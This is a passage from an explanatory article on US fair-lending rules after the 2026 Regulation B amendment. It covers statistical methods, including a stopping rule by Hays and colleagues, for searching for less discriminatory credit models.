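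In April 2026 the Bureau also amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It removed the provisions on disparate impact and added a statement that the act does not provide for such liability. The Bureau had received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21, 2026.

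Fair housing and advocacy organizations sued on May 27, according to National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Rollback* (2026). They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing will run into January 2027.

Courts have consistently read the act as prohibiting disparate impact, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether they will accept the Bureau's new interpretation. Liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many states' laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders against abandoning disparate impact analysis altogether. As of late 2026, a mortgage lender can therefore still face a claim that it overlooked a less discriminatory model. For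 other consumer loans, such a claim depends on state law or on a court rejecting the Bureau's interpretation.

### The least disparate of 100 models

A longer search helps applicants only if the model it selects is also less discriminatory for new people. Laufer and colleagues tested this with a very simple search. For each learning method, they trained 10,000 models that differed only in either the random resample of the training data or the random seed. They drew up to 100 of these models, chose the one with the smallest difference in approval rates between groups on one set of people, and measured that model's difference on another set.

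The table compares the model chosen from 100 with the average of the models in the draw. Usefulness is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate. The last column shows how often the chosen model also had the smallest disparity on the test data.

| Dataset and search | Change in disparity | Change in usefulness | Chosen model was best on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree, resampling | −0.045 | −0.011 | 73% |
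| Adult, logistic regression, resampling | −0.017 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, resampling | −0.010 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.006 | +0.013 | 30% |
| German credit, decision tree, resampling | −0.002 | −0.001 | 1% |
| German credit, logistic regression, resampling | −0.014 | −0.006 | 2% |
| German credit, random forest, resampling | −0.006 | +0.003 | 1% |
| German credit, random forest, new seeds | +0.002 | −0.003 | 0.4% |

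On Adult, all four searches reduced the disparity in at least 95% of 2,000 repetitions, and the random forests also became more useful. The repetitions drew different models but tested them on the same people, so they don't show how much the result would change with new applicants. None of the reductions was reliable on German credit, a small dataset on which the models' disparities were tiny to begin with. Results on the first set of people barely helped predict which of the 100 models would be best on the second, where a random pick would be right 1% of the time.

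Some scholars have suggested holding it against a company if it considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. The last column is a reason for caution, because a company could reject such a model in good faith. Even on Adult, the random forest searches usually rejected a model that did better on the test data, although the selection rule was sensible.

### When one more model is not worth training

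Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a way to decide when to stop. The lender keeps training models that meet its accuracy requirement and remembers the smallest gap so far. The expected gain from one more model is

chance that it beats the best so far × expected size of the improvement if it does

Suppose training and checking a model costs $20, and the lender values each percentage point cut from the gap at $200. Another model is worth training only if it is expected to cut the gap by at least 0.1 percentage points. This expected cut is the product of two factors. The lender doesn't know either one, so Hays and colleagues put an upper limit on each.

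The limit on the first factor assumes that all the models are independent draws from the same training procedure. The 102nd model is then as likely as any other to be the best of the first 102, so its chance of beating the earlier models is about 1% on average. But the chance could be higher if the first 101 models were unusually poor. If the next model has a chance p of beating the best so far, then all 101 earlier models fell outside the best fraction p of possible results, which happens with probability (1 − p)¹⁰¹. This probability falls to 5% when p is 2.9%, so a lender who had decided beforehand to train 101 models could be 95% confident that p is no higher than 2.9%.

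A lender who looks at the results after every model could stop at a misleading moment, so the limit has to hold at all moments at once. After t models, with a failure probability of α, it is

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

For t = 101 and α = 0.05, this is 1 − 2,001^(−1/100), or about 7.3%. The table shows what the freedom to stop at any time adds to the limit:

| Models trained | Average chance that the next is best | 95% limit, length fixed beforehand | 95% limit, free to stop at any time |
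|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.3% | 23.8% | 41.2% |
| 101 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

For the second factor, the simplest limit is the current gap, because a gap can't be smaller than zero. If the best gap after 101 models is 5 percentage points, the expected gain is at most 5 × 0.073, or about 0.37 points, and the lender should continue. If the gap stayed at 5 points, the lender could stop after about 450 models. A lender who assumes that very small gaps are no more common than slightly larger ones can halve the limit on the improvement and could stop after about 205 models.

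A court could also work backwards from when a lender stopped searching. A lender that stopped after 101 models with a gap of 5 points was willing to give up an expected gain of up to 0.37 points rather than pay for another model, and the court can ask whether that was reasonable.

To test the rule, Hays and colleagues used Adult, employment data for Alabama from Folktables (a collection of prediction tasks based on US census data) and New York mortgage data collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). They treated each dataset as the whole population, so they knew every model's true gap, and drew samples of 3,000 people from it. On each of 45 samples, they trained 5,000 models with each of three learning methods.

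The gap between white and other applicants often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from another model was hundredths of a percentage point for every dataset and method, and for several it was extremely small after fewer than ten. A lender following the rule would usually stop tens of models later than one who knew the true gains. The delay was even longer for logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

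These figures come from small samples of public data. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on a real lender's much larger datasets to cost more and to vary less, which would make retraining less useful. In their own experiments, computing time cost about $0.00004 per model. If that were the lender's only cost and a percentage point were still worth $200, the lender would have to train nearly 600 million models before it could stop at a gap of 5 points. Under the rule, the objection about endless searches therefore becomes a question of how the cost of training compares with the value of a smaller gap, and the lender or a court has to set that value.

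### Selection effects and adaptive searches

The lender sees only measured gaps, and the smallest of many measured gaps usually understates that model's true gap. Hays and colleagues therefore assume that, on average, measurement understates the gap of each new best model by at least as much as it did for the model it replaces. The true gap then falls, on average, by no more than the measured gap does, so the limit on the measured gain also applies to the true gain. The assumption is plausible when all candidates are of one kind. It could fail if all models with a measured gap of 0.04 were ordinary ones with a true gap of 0.10, and all models with a measured gap of 0.03 were of an unusual kind with a true gap of 0.03. The measured gain would then be 0.01 and the true gain 0.07.

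Even when the assumption holds, the rule doesn't guarantee anything about the chosen model's true gap. In the earlier example of 100 configurations that all had a true gap of 0.10, the smallest measured gap averaged 0.034. The rule would correctly indicate that further search had little to gain, but the lender would still need new data to learn that the chosen model's gap was 0.10.

The guarantee also covers only the training procedure that the lender chose. A lender that varies only the random seed may soon show that more seeds are not worth trying, even though a different set of inputs might halve the gap. Hays and colleagues suggest moving on to another part of model development at that point. The procedure can also be broader, picking a learning method and hyperparameters at random for each model, as long as the probabilities stay the same throughout. Ordinary random search therefore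 qualifies.

Bayesian optimization and evolutionary algorithms do not qualify, because they use earlier results to choose the next configuration. Suppose a Bayesian search tries 61 configurations from across the search space and finds that strong regularization narrows the gap. It then concentrates on strongly regularized models, half of which beat the best so far. The formula would put the chance that the 62nd model is an improvement at no more than 11%, but the chance is 50%. The 62 models are no longer equally likely to be the best, because the search used the earlier results to choose the 62nd.

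Hays and colleagues leave adaptive searches to future work. For now, a lender can use an adaptive search to find a promising region, fix a distribution over the configurations there, and apply the rule to new random draws from it. The guarantee then covers further draws from that distribution but not a longer adaptive search.
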